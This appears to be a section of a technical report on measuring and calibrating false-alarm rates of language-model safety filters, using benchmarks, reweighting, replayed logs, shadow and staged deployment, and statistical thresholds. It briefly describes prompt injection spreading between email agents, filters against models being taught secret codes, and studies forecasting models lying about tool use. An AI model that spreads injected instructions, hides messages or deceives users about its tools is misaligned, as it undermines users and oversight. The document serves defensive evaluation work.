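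Outside language-model safety, *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard for web applications that raised no false alarms on hand-written, replayed or browser-driven requests, although the browser reached parts of the applications that the synthetic data had missed.

### PGuard and "real-world benign traffic"

The largest published comparison of test sets, *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 filter configurations. The paper introduces a family of filters from Alibaba and tests them against eight others. It reports false alarms on two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, and on what the paper calls real-world benign traffic.

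The traffic in the PGuard comparison comes from two public collections, Alpaca and WildChat, not from Alibaba's users. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's instructions in 2023 as training data for another model, so they aren't traffic. WildChat does come from real people, but they were using a product that wasn't Alibaba's. The comparison can therefore show whether a filter's rate on a benchmark predicts its rate on real people's requests, but not how PGuard behaves in service.

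The table gives the share of requests that each of the eight other filters flagged, in order of their WildChat rates.

| Filter | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |
| NExT-Guard | 18.51% | 16.24% | 0.16% | 5.42% |
| WildGuard | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| SIREN | 25.75% | 19.07% | 3.59% | 6.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 10.46% | 4.50% | 0.39% | 9.95% |
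| YuFeng-XGuard | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 12.88% | 7.71% | 0.43% | 13.02% |
| PolyGuard | 3.82% | 8.72% | 0.55% | 14.98% |

The benchmarks were poor predictors. YuFeng-XGuard flagged only 0.30% of OR-Bench, by far the lowest rate, but 10.32% of WildChat. NExT-Guard flagged 16.24% of OR-Bench but only 5.42% of WildChat. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Across these eight filters, the rank correlation with WildChat is −0.14 for OR-Bench and −0.43 for XSTest. Eight filters are too few to show that the relation is negative, but there is no sign of the positive relation a developer would need.

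Flag rates on Alpaca predicted the filters' order on WildChat a little better, with a correlation of 0.40, but were useless for predicting the WildChat rates themselves. Every filter flagged a larger share of WildChat than of Alpaca, from about 2 times as large for SIREN to 43 times for YuFeng-XGuard.

The six versions of PGuard show a similar pattern. Their rates range from 2.18% to 17.69% on OR-Bench, an eightfold difference, but only from 7.04% to 9.55% on WildChat. A developer who picked the version with the lowest OR-Bench rate would have had a WildChat rate of 7.43%. The version with the lowest WildChat rate, 7.04%, flagged 11.46% of OR-Bench prompts.

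A serious problem with the WildChat column, though, is that Lin and colleagues treat every request in it as benign, and some surely aren't. PGuard's policy has 29 categories of risk, including pornography, abuse and unqualified medical advice, and people often ask chatbots for such things. Many of PolyGuard's flags may be correct. GradSafe has the lowest WildChat rate in the table, but it also let through 62% of attacks in the tests by Min and colleagues. Reading a few hundred of the flagged requests for each filter could change the ranking considerably.

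The breadth of the policy also explains why PGuard flagged more than 7% of WildChat while Anthropic's filters flagged 0.1%. Anthropic's filters cover a few kinds of weapons that hardly anyone asks about. Their success with WildChat is therefore weak evidence for a filter that also covers sexual content or harassment, where borderline requests are much more common and people disagree about which ones to allow.

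A test-set rate for one team's filter can't be checked against a live-traffic rate for another's, even when the two are similar. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, a filter built on the method of Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.08% of queries across five task sets, close to the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its own filter on live traffic. But the two filters were trained on different data and protected different models, and the task sets are largely mathematics, programming and school science, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

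### How far the agreement goes

For filters with a narrow policy, the average flag rate on old chat logs has predicted the average on a live chat product to within a factor of about three, overestimating it rather than underestimating it. This conclusion rests mainly on two filters from one company, which also decided what to publish. A developer whose test set had badly underestimated its production rate would have had less reason to publish the result.

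WildChat is real traffic, so the Anthropic pairs show that traffic from one chatbot can stand in for traffic from another. They don't show that requests written by a model, or by researchers trying to provoke refusals, can do the same. The only evidence on requests of these kinds is Uber's partial pair and the PGuard comparison, and the PGuard comparison is discouraging. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to include real traffic when they evaluate a filter. A company releasing its first product has no traffic of its own, so public chat logs are the closest substitute it can get.

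Even when average rates match exactly, the rate for one subject can be far off. Chemistry, the subject closest to what the 2025 filter was meant to block, is the best example. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick out WildChat conversations that were clearly about chemistry, and sampled 500 with a single turn and 500 with several. Without the filter, the model refused 3.6% of the 1,000 conversations. The filter blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase in the refusal rate on general Claude.ai traffic.

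The 3.4% excludes any request that both the model and the filter would have refused, so the filter's own flag rate was between 3.4% and 7.0%. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the instructions for selecting conversations required only that they be about chemistry, and a question about buying restricted chemicals would have qualified.

The researchers also ran the filter on chemistry questions from two exams for language models. It flagged 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, which are at school and college level, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which specialists wrote to be too hard for skilled people from other fields. The rate on real chemistry conversations was between the two, and much closer to the MMLU rate. A developer with only the GPQA result would have expected the filter to refuse about a quarter of chemistry questions, several times the actual rate for the average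 chemistry user. For research chemists, however, GPQA may have predicted the rate better than MMLU.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the high false alarm rate on GPQA to the filter's limited ability to interpret difficult chemistry. In support, they found that among filters equally good at stopping attacks, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on both exams.

These figures also suggest that chemistry was not the main source of the extra refusals on Claude.ai. If the filter added 3.4 points on chemistry and nothing elsewhere, chemistry would have to make up 11% of all conversations to produce an overall increase of 0.38 points. That seems far too high for a general chatbot. Chance could explain some of the gap, given how few conversations were involved. The filter may also have been refusing conversations about other things. For example, the researchers had also trained it to block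 attempts to set up a secret code with the model, and it might mistake a harmless puzzle about ciphers for such an attempt. A test set of only chemistry questions would have missed these false alarms.

The 2026 filters show that two filters can have the same average refusal rate and still treat one subject differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with separate filters after setting all of them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. They give no figures for this difference. They still used a probe in the final system, where it contributes 55% of the score for any exchange that reaches the second stage. The system's overall rate of 0.05% doesn't show whether the problem with scientific requests remains.

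A filter can have a low overall flag rate and still flag a large share of the requests in a subject that makes up little of the traffic. If a subject makes up a share *s* of all requests, and the filter flags a share *F* of all requests, the filter can flag at most *F*/*s* of the requests in that subject. When *F* is 0.05%, that limit is 0.5% for a subject that accounts for a tenth of traffic and 5% for one that accounts for 1%. If one request in 2,000 came from a toxicologist, the filter could flag all of those requests without pushing the overall rate above 0.05%.

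## Correcting for the difference: reweighting, replayed traffic and silent trials

If a test set differs from real traffic only in its mix of subjects, a developer can correct the estimate by reweighting the subjects to match real traffic. The overall false-positive rate is the average of the rates for each subject, weighted by that subject's share of benign requests. The table shows the calculation for an invented filter.

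| Subject | Rate within subject | Share of test set | Contribution | Share of real traffic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.01% | 79% | 0.0079% | 57% | 0.0057% |
| Coding | 0.1% | 20% | 0.0200% | 40% | 0.0400% |
| Biology | 20% | 1% | 0.2000% | 3% | 0.6000% |
| All | | 100% | 0.23% | 100% | 0.65% |

With the same filter and threshold, the false alarm rate is almost three times as high on real traffic as on the test set. Biology makes up 3% of real requests and causes 93% of the false alarms. Coding's share of requests doubles in real traffic, but this adds only 0.02 percentage points to the false alarm rate. For this filter, the developer needs a good estimate of biology's share, and rough estimates are enough for the rest.

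### Reweighting the test set

The same correction can be made request by request, by weighting each test request by its subject's share of real traffic divided by that subject's share of the test set. Here the weights are 0.72 for chat, 2 for coding and 3 for biology. In a test set of a million requests, the filter would raise 79 false alarms on chat, 200 on coding and 2,000 on biology. Multiplying these by their weights gives 57, 400 and 6,000, a total of 6,457 per million requests, or 0.65% as before.

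Statisticians call the general method importance weighting. The weight is the density of a request in real traffic (roughly, how common requests like it are) divided by its density in the test set. *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) explains that an average weighted this way over one source equals the plain average over the other if a given input has the same outcome in both. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this condition, called covariate shift, to Shimodaira (2000).

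Reweighting by subject assumes that the filter flags the same share of benign biology requests in the test set as in real traffic, which can easily be false. Suppose half of the biology requests in the test set are school questions, flagged 2% of the time, and half are research questions, flagged 38% of the time. The average is 20%, as in the table. If nine in ten real biology requests are school questions, the real rate for biology is 5.6% and the overall rate is 0.21%. Reweighting by subject would have moved the estimate from 0.23%, which was nearly right, to 0.65%. Sharma and colleagues measured very different flag rates on two chemistry exams, which suggests that gaps of this size do occur within a subject.

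Finer groups make the condition more plausible but leave fewer requests in each. Five subjects, three lengths and four languages make 60 groups, so a test set of 10,000 requests averages 167 per group. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends choosing a few relevant features before weighting, for a similar reason. For a safety filter, subject, technical level and length are probably the features to keep.

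Weighting also makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each request. This is the number of equally weighted requests that would give about the same precision. *JAWS* (2022) tested this idea on prediction intervals and found that a weighted method's results varied about as much as those of an unweighted method on a data set cut down to the effective size.

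The 10,000 test requests in the example have an effective sample size of about 7,700, but this overstates the precision of the estimate because the formula uses only the weights, and nearly all the false alarms come from 100 biology requests. If the true biology rate is 20%, chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 28 flags among those 100, which would put the overall estimate anywhere between 0.41% and 0.89%. With 2,000 biology requests, the range would shrink to between 0.59% and 0.70%. A test set therefore needs plenty of requests in the subjects where the filter misfires, even if its mix differs from that of real traffic, because the weights correct for the difference.

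The survey also describes shrinking large weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Researchers devised this method for training models. When used in an estimate, it removes only part of the error. In the example, a power of one half gives 0.39%.

The weights are themselves estimates. In a simulation on prediction intervals, *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) found that estimating them from a separate sample of the source data always made the results more variable. Estimating them from the same data that the method was weighting did not, as long as the unlabelled sample from the target was equally large. For a filter, this probably means the developer should calculate the weights from the share of each subject in the actual test set. If the developer asked a model for 1% biology and it wrote 1.3%, the weight should use 1.3%.

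Reweighting can also correct a test set after some items have been removed. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), a model rewrote benchmark questions in many personal styles, and the researchers discarded rewrites that failed a check on their meaning. Since more complex questions could fail more often, they sorted the original questions into ten groups by difficulty and reweighted the remaining rewrites to restore the original mix. A developer who discards prompts with disputed labels could similarly reweight the remaining prompts by subject.

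### Requests that the test set lacks

Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of request that is missing from the test set, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by that kind's share of the test set, which is zero. Suppose 2% of real requests are long automated tasks and the test set contains none. The estimate of 0.65% then covers only the other 98%. The overall rate is 0.63% plus 2% of an unknown rate, so it lies between 0.63% and 2.63%. If the filter flags one long task in ten, the overall rate is 0.83%.

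An OpenAI study shows how inaccurate such estimates can be, though it measured misbehaviour by models, not false alarms by filters. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes how five OpenAI models wrote new answers to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and compares the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour tied to agents, such as lying about the use of tools, as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so they gave models little opportunity to act as agents.

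Adding a second benchmark may not cover the requests that the first one misses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, and the two benchmarks partly overlapped. The gap between benchmark prompts and real queries is expected, since harmful prompts should differ from ordinary ones. But a developer could compare a benign test set with a chat log in the same way, and look for groups of real requests with no close match in the test set.

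### Finding a likely mix and reporting a range

Since 2025, AI companies have published large studies of what people use their products for. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations, in which programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. The two studies use different categories, but that probably isn't enough to explain an eightfold gap. A developer who used the traffic mix of the wrong chatbot would therefore misjudge the share of coding badly. That error would hardly matter in the worked example, where moving 31% of traffic from chat to coding adds only 0.03 points, but it could matter a great deal for a filter against cyberattacks.

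Biology's share is harder to find because these studies mostly sort conversations by occupation or purpose. Three studies from late 2026 focus on scientists and can help divide research use among fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) compares scientific fields across 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields, including biology and chemistry. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Liao and colleagues' sample can't give biology's share of all traffic, however, because it includes only scientists on a special ChatGPT plan and so leaves out users such as pupils revising for exams and nurses checking doses.

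The mix of subjects also changes over time. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because of student holidays, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use of its chat and Cowork products rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Just before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The form of a request also depends on the product. People producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork, but typed a single prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A filter that scores every message could therefore have quite different false alarm rates in two products with the same mix of subjects.

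A developer's own older product is usually a better guide than someone else's, but a launch brings in new users, who may behave differently. On Claude.ai, 44% of the newest users' conversations were about personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Pilot users show what people do with the new product itself, but the company chose whom to invite, so they may include a far larger share of specialists than the public will. Public chat logs have the opposite bias, towards casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

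The traffic mix is so uncertain that a single corrected number would be misleading. The next table holds coding at 40% of traffic and varies biology's share and the filter's false-positive rate on biology requests. The 12% and 28% rates are the limits of what chance could produce with a sample of 100 biology requests.

| Biology's share of traffic | 12% of biology flagged | 20% flagged | 28% flagged |
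|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 3% | 0.41% | 0.65% | 0.89% |
| 5% | 0.65% | 1.05% | 1.45% |

The developer could then report a best guess of 0.65% and a range of 0.17% to 1.45%. The extremes require two errors in the same direction, so they are less likely than the middle. More biology prompts would narrow the table's range from left to right, but only better information about users would narrow it from top to bottom.

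*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark authors publish scores weighted for a few typical settings alongside the plain average. For a filter, publishing the false alarm rate for each subject would be even more useful. A tutoring company could then weight the biology rate by its own share of biology requests, which the developer can't know.

### Replaying an older product's logs

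Reweighting relies on a summary of real traffic, but a developer with an earlier product can run the new filter directly on that product's stored requests. If the filter also checks answers, the developer has to use the new model to generate answers to those requests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays ChatGPT traffic to test an unreleased model. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations and cut each conversation off after the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer, and another model labels it. The researchers wanted to forecast misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools, but a developer could run a filter on the same simulated exchanges.

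Across about 1.3 million conversations from four product releases, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers then repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. They found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, while changes in what users asked accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most. This is encouraging for filters that read only the request, because testing them doesn't require simulated answers.

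For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast did about as well as replay. It assumed that each category's rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Replay came closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, though it came closer in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least half. So the old filter's measured rate may be good enough for a minor update, and replay is worth doing when the policy, the model or the threshold has changed a lot.

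Companies without their own logs can replay public ones, but the estimates are less accurate. The average error was a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic and 2.44 with the public WildChat logs. Recent logs also seem to be better than old ones. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, and Williams and colleagues concluded that they should perhaps have used only the latest traffic.

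Replay requires people to read and label the flagged requests, which privacy rules may forbid. Williams and colleagues used a model as the grader and reported only totals. A model grader can make the same mistakes as the filter, so a developer would still want people to check some of its labels.

Privacy also limits which logs are available. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, API requests, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. The missing customers probably include biotechnology and security companies, whose staff are the people a biology or cybersecurity filter tends to block.

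Old logs also reflect how people used the old product. Someone who found that it refused virology questions may have stopped asking them, and nobody asked for an overnight task it couldn't do. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden jump in a model's capabilities. Agent sessions are even harder to replay because the responses depend on files and services that have since changed. To replay coding sessions from OpenAI's employees, the researchers had a model imitate the missing tools. A second model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, at first chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and other aids, the second model chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing.

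### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the new filter scores live requests while the current system still decides what users get. The traffic is current, but any one week or month can be unusual. Cunningham and colleagues ran their trial from 1 December to 1 January, when many students and office workers are on holiday, so the mix of requests may not have been typical.

Even a short silent trial can expose a mistake that a small test set misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a program that watches an AI agent's output for signs of fabricated content, such as repeated boilerplate. The program raised no false alarms on its four benign test cases, but on its first day of silent running it flagged a star-rating field that about ten legitimate sources shared. It would have flagged the field every day if the developers hadn't fixed the rule that day. The program then flagged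 nothing for 26 days, which is good evidence about false alarms but doesn't show that it can catch fabricated content.

Many developers will already have an older filter in force. In their account of Uber's Persona Guardrail, Pal and colleagues warn against treating such a filter's decisions as the right answers. They compare the silent version with the active one to find requests worth investigating, but they don't count disagreements as errors. Some invented numbers for 100,000 requests show why.

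| Flagged by | Requests | Benign, according to people who read them |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 200 | 150 |
| Only the active filter | 30 | 10 |
| Only the silent filter | 20 | 15 |

The filters disagree on 50 requests, or 0.05%. The silent filter raises 150 + 15 = 165 false alarms, a rate of about 0.17%. Most of these are requests that the active filter also wrongly flags, so they don't appear among the disagreements. A silent filter identical to the active one would show no disagreements and still have a false-positive rate of 0.16%.

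To label production requests, Pal and colleagues give a stronger model the agent's policy and the exchange, but withhold the filter's decision so that it can't influence the label. Independent reviewers then settle every case where the model and the filter disagree, along with a sample of cases where they agree, since both may be wrong in the same way. The team also keeps the examples it uses to improve the filter separate from those it uses to measure it, and limits how many can come from one source so that a single busy customer can't determine the rate.

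Uber keeps only a sample of the content, minimises or redacts personal details, and deletes the sample after a fixed period, so reviewers have to finish before then.

A silent filter never blocks anyone, so the developer can't observe how people respond to a block. Many would probably rephrase the question and try again. If a silent filter wrongly flags 40 requests from 40 people, and each of them would have made two more attempts that it also flagged, the same filter would record 120 false alarms if it were blocking requests. A filter that is already active can also distort the silent filter's record, because when it blocks a request before the model answers, a silent filter that reads answers has nothing to score.

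### Staged release

In a staged release, which engineers often call a canary release, the filter starts to block requests, but only for a small share of users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the steps for testing automatic controllers of systems such as telecoms networks in order of risk: offline tests, replay, a silent trial, a limited release, and a full release. Uber similarly applies a new policy to limited traffic first once it has passed its silent trial, and returns to the old policy if results get worse.

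Pal and colleagues report that the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests in production, a lower rate than on their test set. The filter also has a length limit, and the 2.1% of production requests that exceed it never reach the deciding model. If users get a refusal in those cases, the limit blocks more requests than the model's mistakes do, and a developer who counts only the model's decisions would miss those refusals.

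Of the three methods, only this one records whether people rephrase, complain, appeal or leave after a block. Reviewers still have to read the flagged requests, because complaints are a poor substitute for labels. Many people leave without complaining, and some attackers complain too. The developer should choose the users at random, because volunteers are likely to be more patient and more technical than other users. It is also better to assign each user to one filter than to assign each request separately. Otherwise, someone blocked by the new filter could try again and get an answer through the old filter that the new one might have blocked.

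A small group can easily include no one from a rare profession. If one user in 2,000 is a toxicologist and the first stage covers 1,000 users, there is a 61% chance that it includes none. If the company draws the first group from its existing customers, it will also miss people who sign up because of the new model's abilities.

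## Choosing the blocking threshold, and how the rate moves afterwards

Reweighting, replay and silent trials all estimate the false alarm rate at a threshold the developer has already picked. Developers often start instead with a rate they can accept and look for the threshold that produces it, as Anthropic did when it set most of its 2026 filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

### From a target rate to a threshold

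Suppose the target is 0.1% and the developer has 10,000 benign requests that played no part in training the filter. These requests are the calibration set, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the filter on all 10,000 requests and record the scores.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply the target by the number of requests: 0.1% × 10,000 = 10.
4. Use the tenth-highest score as the threshold.

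If the tenth-highest score is 0.62, the filter flags everything that scores 0.62 or more, which is ten of the 10,000 requests. Statisticians call that score the 99.9% quantile of the benign scores. If the eleventh-highest score were also 0.62, the filter would flag one request too many, and the developer would have to raise the threshold to the next higher score.

When a filter scores an answer after every token, the developer should sort answers by their highest score, since a single score over the threshold is enough to stop an answer. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) count false alarms this way in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A developer who sorted the scores of individual tokens instead could interrupt far more than one answer in 1,000.

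Harmful requests left in the calibration set push the threshold up. If four of the ten highest-scoring requests are real attempts to get help with a weapon, the filter raises only six false alarms on the set. The false-positive rate is then about 0.06%, and the filter misses more attacks than it would at the intended 0.1%.

Once the threshold is fixed, the false-positive rate on any test set can be counted directly, but published rates can still be wrong. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, rechecked 21 published versions of a filter called DonkeyRail. The filter's code had estimated the rates at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between other thresholds. For one version, this gave a false-positive rate of 50.0%, while a direct count gave 23 of 1,500, or 1.5%.

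### When one example sets the threshold

With only 1,000 benign requests and the same target of 0.1%, the third step gives 1, so the threshold is the highest score in the set, and one odd request sets how strict the filter will be for everyone. If the developer had not collected that request, the threshold would have been the second-highest score, which might be much lower.

The next table shows how much this matters. Its figures hold if the calibration requests are a random sample of future benign traffic and no two scores are equal. The last column gives the range that would contain the filter's true false-positive rate nine times out of ten.

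| Calibration requests | Requests at or above the threshold | Range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.005% to 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.054% to 0.157% |
| 25,000 | 25 | 0.070% to 0.135% |

A developer with 1,000 requests could easily end up with three times as many false alarms as intended, or with a threshold so high that the filter flags almost nothing.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) have a written rule to set a threshold only where they expect at least 25 false positives in the calibration set. Their detector, described in *IDEALENS*, judges whether a person or an AI came up with the ideas in a document. They calibrated it on 80,000 documents by human writers, so the lowest target false positive rate the rule allows is about 0.03% (25 / 80,000). They also set separate thresholds for eight kinds of document, such as news articles and personal blogs. Each of those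 rests on 10,000 documents, so the lowest target is 0.25%. By the same rule, a safety filter with a target of 0.1% would need at least 25,000 benign requests for calibration.

### What the guarantees promise

Several statistical methods use a calibration set to guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate for future requests. They differ in how many false alarms they allow on the calibration set. The table compares them for 10,000 calibration requests and a target rate of 0.1%.

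| Method | False alarms allowed on the calibration set | Promise about future benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | None |
| Conformal threshold | 9 | At most 0.1% flagged, averaged over possible calibration sets |
| Neyman–Pearson threshold, 95% confidence | 4 | At most 0.1% flagged, for at least 95% of possible calibration sets |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound, 95% confidence | No threshold qualifies | The same as for Neyman–Pearson |

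The conformal method assumes that the next benign request comes from the same source as the 10,000 calibration requests, so it is equally likely to take any of the 10,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top ten is 10 / 10,001, just under 0.1%. The developer sets the threshold just above the tenth-highest calibration score, which leaves nine false alarms among the calibration requests. In general, with *n* calibration requests and *k* false alarms among them, (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) must not exceed the target. With fewer than 999 requests, no threshold can meet a target of 0.1%, because the fraction is too large even when *k* = 0.

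The conformal guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. A developer has just one set, which may give a threshold that is too low or too high. In this example, there is a 46% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%.

Neyman–Pearson classification limits one kind of error, here false alarms, and looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors of the other kind within that limit. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a version by Tong, Feng and Li (2018) in which the limit holds with a probability the developer chooses. The number 4 in the table comes from the binomial distribution. A filter with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would raise ten false alarms on 10,000 requests on average. It would raise four or fewer only 3% of the time, but five or fewer 7% of the time, so five is too many for 95% confidence.

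The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the distribution of scores in a sample can stray from the true distribution. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply it to a detector that learns only from safe examples. If the developer sets the threshold for a target *q* on *m* safe examples, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true false-positive rate is no more than

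*q* + √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*m*))

With 10,000 examples and *δ* = 5%, the second term is 1.36 percentage points. A threshold set for a 0.1% false alarm rate is therefore guaranteed only to keep the rate at or below 1.46%, and shrinking the second term to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million examples. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, including those in the middle of the score range, where chance errors are largest.

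*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) uses the same inequality for a detector of AI-written text. *MEMSAD* (2026), which describes a detector of poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory, shows that such bounds can be uninformative in small samples. With 200 calibration examples and a tolerance of one percentage point, the part of its bound that covers the threshold is above 1, which places no limit on a probability.

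A stronger guarantee against false alarms requires a higher threshold, so the filter detects less. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, the conformal threshold caught more of the wrong solutions than a high-probability one. None of these guarantees covers how many harmful requests the filter will catch. Using scores from Meta's Llama Guard, Schirmer and colleagues detected less than 80% of successful attacks in a set of red-team conversations, although false alarms stayed within the limit.

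All of these guarantees assume that calibration requests and future benign requests come from the same distribution. The conformal method needs only a slightly weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that the order of the requests carries no information. More calibration data doesn't help if these assumptions are false. A million requests to a 2023 chatbot can give a very precise estimate of the 99.9% quantile for that chatbot's users, but the quantile for a new product's users may be different.

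IdeaLens shows how far the false positive rate can move from its target on new data, even when the threshold is well calibrated. At a target of 1%, the calibration set contains 800 false positives, so chance has little effect on the threshold. Across 19 other collections of human writing, the detector flagged an average of 0.6%, but it flagged almost none of about 10,000 ordinary web pages and 4.8% of the human texts in the DetectRL-X benchmark. In that benchmark, it flagged 5.7% of texts under 500 words and 0.5% of longer ones, and the calibration set had no texts under 500 words. Length can't fully explain the high rate, because short texts in most of the other collections weren't flagged nearly as often. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that the rate may not hold outside the calibration data, and they report the measured rate for every collection.

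### A threshold that failed on new templates

In an experiment from November 2026, Xiao measured the effect of changing the wording and format of legitimate tasks after calibration. The filter, DonkeyRail, tries to stop malicious instructions from spreading between email agents. It gives a high score to a reply that repeats a lot of text from the old emails the agent consulted, because an agent that has picked up a malicious instruction may copy it into its reply. False alarms come from agents that repeat text because a user asked them to quote an email.

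Xiao had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, write legitimate replies. Each model wrote 192 calibration replies and 192 test replies, divided equally among four tasks: acknowledging a meeting, quoting an email word for word, paraphrasing one, and reusing one as a template. The calibration and test sets each used 24 request templates, with none in common, and their source emails had different formats.

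The threshold was the smallest number above the fourth-highest calibration score. This rule allowed at most three false alarms in 192, or 1.6%. There were none for either model, so the four highest scores must have been equal, and the threshold was just above the highest score in the set.

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on calibration replies | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| False alarms on test replies | 15 of 192 (7.81%) | 69 of 192 (35.94%) |

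Chance variation in a small sample can't explain the second column. Zero false alarms in 192 replies is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, but not with 36%. However, the replies came from only 24 templates, and the eight replies to each template tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than 192 independent replies would. A benign test set built from a few dozen templates has the same problem.

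The stricter, calibrated threshold also greatly reduced detection. Nineteen replies from GPT-6 Luna went on to spread a planted instruction to two further agents. The filter caught 11 of them at the default threshold of 0.5 and one at the calibrated threshold.

In an earlier run, Xiao used the same request templates in the calibration and test sets and changed only the individual emails. The calibrated threshold raised no false alarms on the 192 test replies, but it also caught none of the 13 spreading replies. A developer who randomly splits one collection into calibration and test halves is running a test close to this easier version, and a good result is weak evidence of how the threshold will perform on new kinds of request.

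The experiment changed templates and email formats together, so it can't show which change made the filter perform worse. Half of the legitimate tasks required heavy copying, probably a far higher share than in real email, so 36% is not a forecast for any product. A filter that compares texts for overlap is also unusually ill-suited to tasks that consist of copying.

### A model update that raised the rate fifteenfold

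The rate can also change when the requests stay the same but the main model is replaced. A filter that reads only the text of a request will still give it the same score, but one that reads answers may not, because the new model writes different answers. Probes are the most vulnerable to a model change because they read the model's internal computations.

Shire and Kim tested this in November 2026. They trained linear probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. Then they updated the model without changing the probes or thresholds, and ran the same held-out prompts through both versions. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

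In the first phase, the researchers set each threshold using 1,000 benign prompts, so it was close to the tenth-highest score and depended heavily on which prompts were in the set. They therefore reshuffled the benign prompts between the calibration and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the results. In the second phase, they used 5,000 calibration prompts.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
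| Type of update | Mostly from a base model to its chat version | Mostly from one chat version to the next |
| False-positive rate at least doubled | 8 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| False-positive rate fell by half or more | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base model. A probe on another layer of the same model flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts before the change and 48.0% after it.

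The one large fall in false alarms is at least as worrying. When version 0.2 of Mistral's chat model replaced version 0.1, false alarms dropped by about 95%, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. A developer who tracked only complaints about false alarms would have thought the probe had improved.

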